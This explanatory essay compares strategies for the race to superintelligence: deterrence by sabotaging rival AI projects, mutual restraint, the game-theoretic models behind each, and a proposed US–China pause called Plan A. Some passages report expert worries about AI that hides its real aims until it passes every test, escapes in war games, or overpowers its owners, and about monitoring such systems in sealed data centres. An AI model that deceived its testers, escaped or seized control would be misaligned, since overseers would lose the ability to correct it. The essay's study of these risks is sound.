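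They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", meaning recursive self-improvement in which AI systems do all the research. It could turn a lead of a few months into a huge gap in capability, and human supervision would be weakest when the AI was changing fastest.

The paper arranges the possible responses as a ladder, from spying through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to hostilities that reach beyond AI. The lower steps give the target a chance to back down and let the attacker show that it is serious without starting a war.

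Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to make this form of deterrence less dangerous. Governments would tell one another which activities they would not tolerate. They would build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and limit the sites' defences so that rivals could still sabotage them. In time, governments would open the data centres to inspection, so that nobody attacked one that only ran chatbots. The United States would keep its AI industry under this strategy. The other two parts of the strategy are staying competitive and keeping dangerous AI and advanced chips away from terrorists.

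The paper also claims that MAIM already describes the present. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide, most companies' security is weak, and the superpowers have the means to interfere. But this is only evidence of what states could do and might want to do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt to developing smarter-than-human AI, published an early critique by David Abecassis, *Refining MAIM* (2025). It asks why, apart from export controls, nobody has yet seen states threaten or sabotage each other's AI projects to stop AI progress. Iran did bomb Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, but as part of a wider conflict with the United States. That attack is evidence that data centres are exposed, but little evidence that a state would risk war to stop a superintelligence.

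### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What provokes the response | An attack | Progress towards superintelligence |
| When the response comes | After the attack | Before the project succeeds |
| How a state knows it must respond | Satellites and radar detect a launch | Spies and analysts judge gradual progress |
| What keeps the standoff stable | Forces that would survive an attack | Projects that would not |
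| What happens if nobody acts | The peace continues | The project continues |

The last row may matter most. During the Cold War, a superpower that held back was fairly safe as long as the other did too. A state that holds back in an AI race may still suffer the disaster that its rival's project causes. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the difference into mathematics. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs *I* to prepare. It succeeds with probability π and wins a prize worth *V*, and otherwise brings a disaster costing *D*. Waiting is worth zero, so striking pays only if

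*V* > (*I* + (1 − π) × *D*) / π.

Starting a nuclear war is harder to justify the worse the war would be. With *I* at 10, π at one half and *D* at 100, the prize must be worth more than 120. If *D* rises to 1,000, the prize must be worth more than 1,020.

In the model's AI race, waiting has no effect on the chance of a global catastrophe. A state therefore faces the same expected loss from catastrophe whether it races or waits, and in a simplified version of the model, racing is the better choice whenever the prize *V* is greater than *I*/π. With the same numbers, the prize need only be worth more than 20, however terrible the disaster. Fear of catastrophe restrained the superpowers, but in this model it does not restrain a state that thinks the others will race anyway.

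MAIM can be read as an attempt to add the missing penalty. If the threat of sabotage cut a project's chance of success from one half to one tenth, the prize would have to be worth more than 100 to make racing worthwhile. A risk of war borne only by the racer would raise that threshold further.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two kinds of deterrence differ but don't think the difference matters much. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from developing nuclear weapons. A saboteur doesn't need to be able to strike back after an attack. It can even remain anonymous, because the chance of sabotage alone makes a project less attractive. They also ask less of MAIM than strategists asked of MAD, since it has to hold only for some years, until states can move to a regime they can verify.

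That answers the charge that MAIM fails tests designed for nuclear weapons, but Iran is an awkward precedent because it had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A successful attack also doesn't always end a programme. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has shown that after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret effort to build a bomb. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, and China did not gain the dominance they feared.

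### When sabotage would pay

A simple rule shows how a government might reason. It is an illustration, and none of the numbers is an estimate. Sabotage pays when

(chance it works × chance the project brings disaster × loss from disaster) > (cost of sabotage + chance of war × loss from war).

Suppose sabotage has an even chance of working, the project has a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster, and the disaster would mean a loss of 100. The left side is 0.5 × 0.2 × 100 = 10. If sabotage itself means a loss of 1 and carries a 10 per cent chance of a war that would mean a loss of 80, the right side is 1 + 0.1 × 80 = 9. The state should therefore sabotage the project, by a narrow margin. If the chance of disaster were 17 per cent, or the chance of war 12 per cent, it should not. No intelligence agency can estimate these chances to within two or three percentage points.

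False alarms make the problem worse. Suppose that one project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and that a real bid has a 60 per cent chance of bringing disaster while an ordinary project has none. The state's analysts catch 90 per cent of real bids but also wrongly flag 10 per cent of ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 real bids and 95 ordinary projects, so about a third of alarms would be correct. The chance of disaster after an alarm would be roughly 19 per cent, and sabotage would still be barely worthwhile. If the analysts wrongly flagged 15 per cent of ordinary projects, that chance would fall to about 14 per cent and the state should hold back.

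If a government waits for better evidence before sabotaging a rival's AI project, the rival may use the time to protect the project, so sabotage may become less likely to work as the case for it grows stronger. A government that expects this will be tempted to act early, when its evidence is weak and it is most likely to be wrong.

### Seeing the danger in time

Jason Ross Arnold developed this worry in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits. Arnold thinks the United States and China would misread each other, both by raising false alarms and by missing real advances. China might stockpile chips for a national cloud computing service, and Washington might mistake this for the start of a bid for dominance. Or American spies might count the chips correctly but miss a new algorithm that made far better use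 of them. He cites Washington's surprise at R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after training it with much less computing power than American companies were using. R1 was not a secret bid for dominance, since DeepSeek published it for anyone to download, but Washington still failed to see it coming.

Arnold has three other concerns. A breakthrough might come faster than a government could confirm it and decide how to respond. Research is spread across a dozen or more laboratories, many with several sites. And the spying that MAIM depends on would look much like industrial espionage, since an agent who can tell how close a laboratory is to superintelligence can probably also copy its methods. Each side would have good reason to hide its work and spread false information about it.

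Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. States will be frightened anyway, they argue, so it is better that they talk about what frightens them and agree on ways to check. This is a persuasive case for talking and checking, but it overlooks that announcing sabotage as a legitimate response makes each misreading more dangerous. A false alarm that might otherwise have led to extra spending or a diplomatic protest could instead lead to sabotage.

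The critics also say that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion, and say that most projections give it months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to respond. MIRI objects that this is about the latest point at which a state could react, and that a recursion might run too fast. Progress towards a recursion is also gradual. Anthropic's Claude already writes most of the code the company adds to its systems, and nobody can say at what percentage a rival should become alarmed. A state can therefore advance in steps, each too small to justify an attack. Models keep improving after training, as developers give them better tools and instructions, so even the developers may not know how close they are to a recursion.

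Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have hinted that they might respond to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how severe an attack would have to be. This example only partly supports their argument, because everybody would notice if a country's power grid went down, however vague the threshold for retaliation, whereas the two sides might disagree about whether a recursion had happened at all.

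MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Foreign governments could monitor both more easily and would have longer to respond. But the threat would also cover much harmless and profitable AI, so a government would accept such a line only if it were far more worried about superintelligence than most seem to be.

### What sabotage could achieve

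Sabotage may delay a project without stopping it, because a developer who discovers interference with a training run can restart from an earlier copy. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably reached only 11 per cent of the machines it could have hit. The RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argued in another early critique that neither superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, and Mazarr restates this view in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the hardware is too bulky and gives off too much heat to move underground easily, that its supply chains are fragile, and that protecting it all would take considerable time and effort and make a developer much less competitive. The two sides are partly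 describing different aims, because delaying one project requires far less than disabling a whole country's AI industry.

But delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Rehman and his colleagues observed that a state loses its project whether it stops voluntarily or a rival sabotages it. Suppose success would be worth 100 and the project costs 20. A state that stops gets nothing. If sabotage works with probability *x*, a state that races can expect 100 × (1 − *x*) − 20, so racing is better than stopping unless *x* is at least 80 per cent. To deter a determined racer, a rival must therefore be able to sabotage the project very reliably or threaten something worse than its loss.

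In MIRI's view, MAIM begins as deterrence by denial, which persuades a rival that its project will fail, but turns into deterrence by punishment if denial is unreliable, and that punishment could extend to general war. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM would still be useful if a state raced anyway. It would push that state away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection, and the state's refusal to stop would reveal its intentions. These benefits are more modest than preventing a bid for dominance.

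*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that a regime of this kind needs AI projects to be secure enough to keep out terrorists and criminals, yet open enough for a rival state to watch and disrupt. Companies could easily end up with too much or too little security, especially while AI is changing both cyberattack and cyberdefence. The need for openness also conflicts with the aims of Amodei and other advocates of a lead, who want to protect American models from the best-resourced states. If they succeed, deterrence could become more dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who give MAIM qualified support, warn that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left.

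### Escalation

A country whose data centres are threatened can threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that the first Trump administration's 2018 review of nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and if so Washington could deter them from attacking American data centres. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Baum and colleagues suggested in 2022 that rival AI powers might coexist fairly peacefully if each threatened to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Their proposal uses deterrence to protect the data centres that states would threaten under MAIM.

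RAND's analysts called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think this confuses self-defence with aggression. In their view, the bid for total power is the coercive act, and governments will come to see it that way, just as they came to accept a doctrine of mutual destruction that would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about how opinion will change, but few governments today would accept an attack on a civilian data centre as self-defence.

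Threatened states may also see less danger than the theory assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the danger as American ones. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts do not expect to reach a point of profound disadvantage soon, and think the competition will depend as much on how widely a country uses AI as on who has the best model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also find that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. They cite Fearon, who now argues that a nuclear power could protect its forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But they add that a government that mistakenly feared losing its deterrent could still be quick to attack in a crisis. Covert sabotage might add to that risk, since a state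 could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already crippled its systems.

In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (December 2025), Delaney estimated how likely the United States would be to back down if it led and China threatened it. He gave about 70 per cent to China expecting near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gave 60 per cent to it acting strongly enough to delay the American effort by at least six months, and if that happened, 60 per cent to the United States backing down. Multiplied, these come to about 25 per cent. They are one analyst's guesses, and small changes to them alter the result a lot. At 80 per cent for each step the result would be 51 per cent, and at 50 per cent it would be about 12. Still, Delaney takes the theory seriously and has reviewed the arguments on both sides, and he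 thinks it more likely than not that events won't follow this sequence.

### More than two states

Most of the debate is about the United States and China, but other states could also threaten sabotage. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to sabotage than China does, because it has little hope of competing. Hendrycks and Khoja say a country with a weak AI programme might even prefer preventive war if it could neither disrupt its rivals nor steal their best models. A bargain between Washington and Beijing would not remove that motive, and might strengthen it if the two developed superintelligence together.

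A mistaken attack on an AI project becomes more likely as more states watch it, because any one of them can attack even if the others see no need to. Suppose that a project does not justify sabotage, but each state watching it has a 10 per cent chance of overestimating the danger badly enough to attack. With one such state, the chance of a mistaken attack is 10 per cent. With four that judge independently, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

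Suppose that the danger is real and every state knows it. Each would rather that another state did the sabotage and ran the risk of war. Take the benefit of 10 and the cost of 9 from the earlier rule, and let one attack protect everybody. A state that acts gains 1, while a state that waits gains 10 if another acts, so it is indifferent when the chance that another acts is one in ten. With two states, each acts 10 per cent of the time, and the chance that at least one acts is 19 per cent. With four, each relies more on the others, and the chance that at least one acts falls to about 13 per cent. Without some coordination, a larger group is therefore less likely to attack when it should, as well as more likely to attack by mistake.

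The leading state could also sabotage its rivals. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether a state might go to war to secure AGI's advantages for itself, as well as to deny them to a rival. American analysts have already discussed striking Chinese data centres if China seemed about to reach AGI first. A leader that sabotaged every competitor could call each attack defensive and end up with the monopoly that MAIM is supposed to prevent. The theory's only safeguard is that the others can sabotage the leader too, which works for China but would not work for a country without strong cyber forces or long-range missiles.

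### Exposed or hardened

The newer proposals from RAND reject MAIM's central prescription. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so no single moment would let one state dominate the rest. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and would have Washington disperse, hide and defend its own. He thinks this "Resilient Equilibrium" would restore the true logic of the Cold War, in which neither side could gain by striking first. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry, along with the means to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims to get the United States through the transition without a disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it.

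Hardening data centres could calm rivals or frighten them, depending on how quickly AI turns into power. If this happens gradually, a rival that cannot destroy American data centres loses little, because it can still catch up, and both sides have less to fear from a surprise attack. If a recursion could bring dominance within months, hardening would remove the rival's last means of stopping it, giving the rival a reason to strike before the hardening was finished. The superpowers faced a similar problem with missile defences, which they restricted in 1972 partly because a shield could make a first strike more tempting. The gradual case looks somewhat more likely on present evidence, but uncertainty about recursion makes it unwise to rely on that, just as it weakens the case for racing.

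### A path to agreement or a substitute for one

Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation". A wary government would accept a halt to dangerous research only if it could detect and stop violations, and the power to sabotage gives it a way to stop them. The threat also gives each side a reason to admit inspectors, since a state that can show its data centres are harmless is less likely to be attacked. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum like that mutual deterrence makes each side slow the other down rather than spur it on, as happens in a race.

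MIRI finds this argument circular. A state must be able to detect a violation before it can credibly threaten to punish one, but the threat is supposed to bring about the inspections that make detection possible. A government could avoid this problem by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but MIRI thinks that would be unprecedented and that states would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

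The Cold War gives the hopeful view some support, because the superpowers became vulnerable to each other before they agreed to stay that way. But neither was sabotaging the other's missile factories while they negotiated. Under MAIM, the lower steps of the escalation ladder are acts of sabotage, and a government that has just lost a training run to a foreign attack may be unwilling to admit inspectors. In exercises that MIRI's analyst has seen, teams playing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both continued their projects more slowly. He admits that the sample is small, and players risk nothing, but this outcome, in which the two sides reach no agreement, is still plausible.

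Threats look more useful once there is a deal to enforce. In the earlier example, a racer was undeterred unless sabotage worked more than 80 per cent of the time, because it gained nothing by stopping. If stopping also led its rival to stop, and that was worth 30, the figure would fall to 50 per cent. An imperfect threat could then be enough, though each side would have to believe that the other would stop. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by Boudreaux and colleagues, who doubt that the major powers can reach a multilateral agreement on AI until they share an idea of what stability would mean. MAIM seems more promising for enforcing such an agreement than for bringing one about. Without an agreement, it would probably leave the two countries still racing, but more slowly and with less trust in each other.

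## The case for mutual restraint

Advocates of mutual restraint think the dangers of the technology are enough to discourage a race, without the threat of sabotage that deterrence adds. A country that built a superintelligence and lost control of it could suffer as badly as its rivals, so each state would have a selfish reason to hold back as long as the others did.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American organisation that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. In the institute's own polling, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait until developers could show it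 was safe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical objection from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, which warned that a ban in the United States alone would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This objection leaves open whether the two countries could hold back together.

### A danger to the winner

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating, because it would maximise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the AI. They conclude that mutual restraint is the only sound strategy. They also argue that the rivals face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

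Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant most of the premises of the case for racing for the sake of argument, but still advise against it. An AI able to overpower rival armies might also overpower its owner, and a rival that feared such an AI might start a war to prevent its development. Competition might also gradually push people to hand decisions to AI until they could no longer take them back. They count five catastrophic risks in all, and point out that making AI reliably do what its makers intend would by itself remove only one.

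Racing would also weaken the safety research that racers rely on. Suppose researchers need eight months with each generation of models to learn how to make the next one safe. If a new generation arrives every year, they finish in time. If racing doubles the pace, a new generation arrives every six months, and they are two months short each time. Much safety research consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, and a bad result is useful only to a developer that is free to stop.

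### How danger changes the game

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both states hold back, 2 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring dominance. A state then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

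In a more general version, the danger can vary. Each country that races adds *x* to both countries' expected losses, where *x* is the added chance of a catastrophe multiplied by the loss it would bring to each. If each racer adds a 5 per cent chance of a catastrophe in which each side would lose 30, *x* is 1.5.

| Race with catastrophe risk | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | −*x*, 4 − *x* |
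| **A races** | 4 − *x*, −*x* | 2 − 2*x*, 2 − 2*x* |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 − *x* by racing, so mutual restraint is stable once *x* exceeds 1. If B races, A gets −*x* by holding back and 2 − 2*x* by racing, so mutual racing stops being stable once *x* exceeds 2. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma when *x* is below 1 and becomes a stag hunt when *x* is between 1 and 2. When *x* is above 2, each state should hold back whatever the other does.

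At *x* = 1.5, a state that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* has an expected payoff of 3*p* − 1.5(1 − *p*) from holding back and 2.5*p* − (1 − *p*) from racing. It should hold back if *p* is more than 50 per cent. In general, *p* must be more than 2 − *x*, so a state needs more than 80 per cent confidence at *x* = 1.2 but only more than 20 per cent at *x* = 1.8.

Even severe danger can fail to stop a race. At *x* = 0.9, each side gets 3 if both hold back and only 0.2 if both race. But if only one side races, it gets 3.1, while its rival's payoff falls from 3 to −0.9. A selfish state ignores its rival's loss, so it races when its rival holds back.

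Another assumption in the table is that a second racer adds as much danger as the first. If one reckless project creates the whole danger, *D*, then racing alone yields 4 − *D*, mutual racing yields 2 − *D*, and holding back against a racer yields −*D*. Mutual restraint is again stable once the danger exceeds 1. But if the other state races, racing is now better by 2 however large *D* is, which is the trap that *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* describes. Greater danger still reduces how confident each state must be that the other will hold back, from 50 per cent at *D* = 3 to 20 per cent at *D* = 9, but some confidence is always necessary. Whether states can hold back without trusting each other therefore depends on whether a second project would make catastrophe more likely.

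### Enmity, numbers and information

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the first formal model of such a race, *Racing to the Precipice*, in 2016. In their model, competing teams can move faster by skimping on safety. They found that the danger can increase with more teams, more enmity between them and, more surprisingly, more information about how capable each team is.

A simplified version with two states, A and B, shows how enmity can lead the trailing state to take more risk. Suppose a state's safety level is the chance that its AI does no harm if it wins the race, and full precautions slow a state by one unit. Each state values its own safe win at 1, a catastrophe at 0, and its rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. Before precautions, A is 0.3 units ahead. If A's safety level is *s*, B can overtake only by setting its own 0.3 lower. Overtaking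 is then worth *s* − 0.3 to B, and letting A win is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, so B overtakes if *e* × *s* is more than 0.3.

To stay ahead, A must cut its safety to 0.3/*e*. When enmity is total (*e* = 1), the chance of a safe outcome is only 30 per cent. It rises to 60 per cent when *e* is 0.5, and when *e* is 0.3 or less, A can take every precaution and still win.

More rivals make the leader less careful because one of them is usually close behind. If abilities are spread at random over a range one unit wide, the best competitor leads the second best by an average of a third of a unit when there are two competitors and a sixth when there are five. With total enmity, this increase from two competitors to five lowers the average chance of a safe outcome from 33 to 17 per cent.

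Information is harmful in such a race because competitors who know they are evenly matched will cut their precautions almost to nothing. Competitors who don't know each other's capabilities have less reason to go that far, since the extra risk may be unnecessary. This finding concerns knowledge of capabilities in a race without rules. If an agreement fixed the precautions, openness would also let each state see whether the other was taking them, which could make both safer.

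### A moratorium between two states

Roussel and colleagues adapt this approach to ask when a moratorium (a temporary halt) would serve each state's own interest. Their model has a frontrunner and a laggard, each of which either races or pauses. The capability gap, Δ, determines which state is more likely to win. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage and runs from 0 to 1. *C* is the harm an uncontrolled superintelligence would do to both states, relative to the value of a safe win. It can exceed 1, which the 2016 model did not allow. The last variable, σ, is technological uncertainty.

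Roussel and colleagues assume that a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins after pausing has none. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers. The median forecast for human extinction is often about 5 per cent, but between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers see at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a comparable disaster. The 15 per cent figure is a judgement, since nobody can measure the risk directly.

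Suppose the two states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning safely, so its expected payoff is 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 per cent of the time, so its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 once *C* exceeds about 1.6, so a mutual pause becomes stable. If its rival races, a state should pause only if *C* exceeds about 8.9.

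| Outcome | What the states do | Value of *C* in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.6 |
| Trust | Both race or both pause, depending on what each expects | 1.6 to 8.9 |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.9 |
| Subversion | The frontrunner pauses and the laggard races | Requires a capability gap |

Subversion appears when one state is far ahead. If the frontrunner has a 95 per cent chance of winning when both pause, it should pause whatever the laggard does. Racing would raise the laggard's chance of winning from 5 to 19 per cent, so it should race unless *C* exceeds about 3.9.

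Restraint is easier when the prize, *W*, is smaller. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for level states drop from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ while *W* stays at 1 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners then gives a less reliable advantage. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas it works more like luck in deciding who wins.

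The thresholds are lower than talk of an inevitable race suggests. In the level case, anyone who thinks human extinction is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good should prefer to pause if the rival does. But in the model, a pause is perfectly safe and the race is a single decision, whereas real governments could change their minds every year. One of the pausing states also eventually wins superintelligence, so the model describes slow, careful development better than an outright ban. The paper has not gone through peer review, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which issued the 2025 statement.

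### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for restraint is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which came out in July 2026. It presents its recommendation, Plan A, as a year-by-year story in which the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. Without the deal, it would arrive in 2030. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, and *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* together describe the main stages.

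| Period | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| Late 2020s | Declare their AI chips and stop all new training runs while they negotiate |
| Early 2030s | Resume training in monitored data centres, under a shared limit on capability that they raise together |
| Mid-2030s | Pause at about the level of the best human experts, and use those AIs to work on safety |
| About 2040 | Build superintelligence, if they are confident they can do so safely |

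The plan mainly targets an intelligence explosion driven by automated research. It would not shut down the AI that people already use. Companies would go on building models, but they would have to publish their research methods. They would keep private the weights of finished models, the numbers that make a model work, so that terrorists could not remove the safeguards.

During the pause in the mid-2030s, the expert-level systems would work in sealed data centres on alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend, while guards and other AIs watched them. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the project, thinks a few months would be far too short. An AI that had learnt to hide its real aims could pass every test until it was too late to correct it. If alignment were still unsolved in 2040, the pause would continue.

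A long delay is also dangerous because the world would keep making chips. If the deal then collapsed, the race would resume with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power. Plan A would therefore put new American data centres in Mongolia and new Chinese ones in Canada. If the deal broke down, each country would destroy its own machines before its rival could seize them. The scenario calls this "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction".

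In the July 2026 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he thinks people would more likely than not lose control of AI under present racing conditions. Even if governments adopt the plan, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent. The project estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that something like the plan will happen.

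These risk estimates are much higher than those in Roussel and colleagues' model, where racing carries the 15 per cent risk and pausing carries none. If racing carried a 50 per cent risk and pausing 15 per cent, a mutual pause in the level case would be stable once *C* exceeded about 0.2. But a state whose rival is racing should keep racing until *C* reached about 22, partly because the model assumes that taking more risk increases speed. With Kokotajlo's figures, both sides would have much more to gain from an agreement, but neither could safely hold back alone.

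Some advocates of restraint want to stop completely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and forbid dangerous research, but leave current AI in use. In the 2026 version, Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. The AI Futures Project takes a full stop seriously but thinks it could plausibly collapse within about ten years, before anyone had made superintelligence safe. It cites the START treaties on nuclear weapons, which lasted about thirty years.

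Critics who want stricter limits reply that Plan A allows too much research to continue. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that open publication would help somebody find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which no government could police. Kokotajlo answered that a ban on sharing ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, though he was open to one if the political will appeared. Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan covers making the chips visible at length but contains no procedure for making decisions. This gap is serious because the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on whether to raise the limit, and a country that thought it was falling behind would have a reason to judge the next step safe.

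### Leaders who doubt the danger

Mutual restraint requires both governments to believe in the danger. Suppose American leaders put *x* in the payoff table at 1.5 while Chinese leaders put it at 0.5. China would then race whatever the United States did, and the United States should race in response, even though both countries would be better off if neither raced.

Kokotajlo suspects this is close to the truth. He thinks China's leaders probably do not take loss of control seriously and believe their position will improve with time. He thinks the American government is more likely to see the risk but may feel less need for a deal because it is ahead.

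He offers other motives that might persuade a sceptic. China might come to prefer an enforced tie if it concluded it could not catch up. American officials might worry that a president or a company with sole control of superintelligence could end democracy at home. Both governments also have reason to fear a war. These motives would help, but they are weaker than a shared fear of catastrophe because they do not push both countries in the same direction. A tie that appeals to the country behind would require the leader to give up its advantage.

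Roussel and colleagues think governments are growing more worried about AI. They cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and the declaration on catastrophic risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain that November. They leave out the reversals, most obviously that President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

An accident might change minds faster than argument. Kokotajlo says that in the about 100 war games his group has run, the players representing the United States and China often agreed to shut down AI, though not in most games. They usually did so too late, for example after a superintelligent AI had escaped. He also recalls that the United States and the Soviet Union became close allies in 1941, after Hitler invaded Soviet territory. But an AI accident would be easier to dismiss than an invasion, because a government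 could blame it on one company's carelessness.

### A laggard's gamble

A state that is behind may risk catastrophe for a chance to overtake its rival. Plan A deals with this by letting other countries catch up, so that they don't need to gamble to avoid domination. Roussel and colleagues' formulas support this approach. With *W* and σ as before, if the frontrunner would win 80 per cent of the time when both pause, a mutual pause is stable only when *C* exceeds about 3.1, whereas a *C* of 1.6 is enough if the two are level.

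But equality is dangerous if the agreement fails. The 80 per cent frontrunner would pause against a racing laggard once *C* exceeded about 2.9, while evenly matched states would keep racing until *C* reached 8.9. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, too, rivals take the fewest precautions when they know they are evenly matched. Plan A therefore depends heavily on its threat to destroy the new data centres. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts that expanding them during the deal is wise only if inspection and that threat both work and rapid expansion brings large benefits.

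### What a pause costs

Slower AI could mean less growth and more deaths from diseases that faster progress might have cured. Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, have criticised Plan A and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. If they are right about the danger, slowing down would do little good.

Plan A's defenders reply that even their slow path would bring extraordinarily fast growth, with output roughly doubling every year in the 2030s. This answer works only if expert-level AI raises growth as much as they expect. If it raises growth by far less, the pause would sacrifice less growth, but the plan would not deliver the abundance it promises.

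Astral Codex Ten adds that the risk of other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, builds up while the world waits for AI that might prevent them. Suppose the risk from building superintelligence now is 15 per cent, each year of safety research cuts the remaining AI risk by a tenth, and each year of waiting adds half a percentage point of risk from everything else, including the collapse of the agreement to pause. The first year of waiting removes 1.5 points of risk and adds only 0.5. After about ten years, the AI risk has fallen to about 5 per cent and another year would remove only half a point, which is no more than it adds, so the pause should end. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone could favour a ten-year pause and oppose a fifty-year one. If safety research made no progress without more capable models, as advocates of racing fear, a pause at today's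 level of capability would only add risk.

### How to tell which game it is

Racing is stable in both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt, so we cannot tell which game two countries are in just by watching them race. There is also disagreement about whether they are racing at all. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing relatively little, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. In June 2026, the historian Niall Ferguson saw two "barely controlled" races, one between companies and one between superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement on AI (Ferguson 2026).

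Observers could learn more from how a state responds when it has good reason to think its rival will hold back than from its refusal of an agreement. In a stag hunt the state should hold back too, while in a prisoner's dilemma it should press on. A state that refuses an agreement might want to win, or it might only doubt that inspectors could catch cheating.

Evidence about the danger would also help. If larger models proved easier to control than smaller ones, *x* would fall and the case for restraint would weaken. Incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face strengthen that case. Kokotajlo regards the attack as a real case of lost control, although it was far from a catastrophe. Researchers would also need to learn whether accidents come mainly from haste or from the technology itself. If haste is the main cause, a second racer adds danger by speeding up the first, and one side's restraint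 does some good even if its rival keeps racing.

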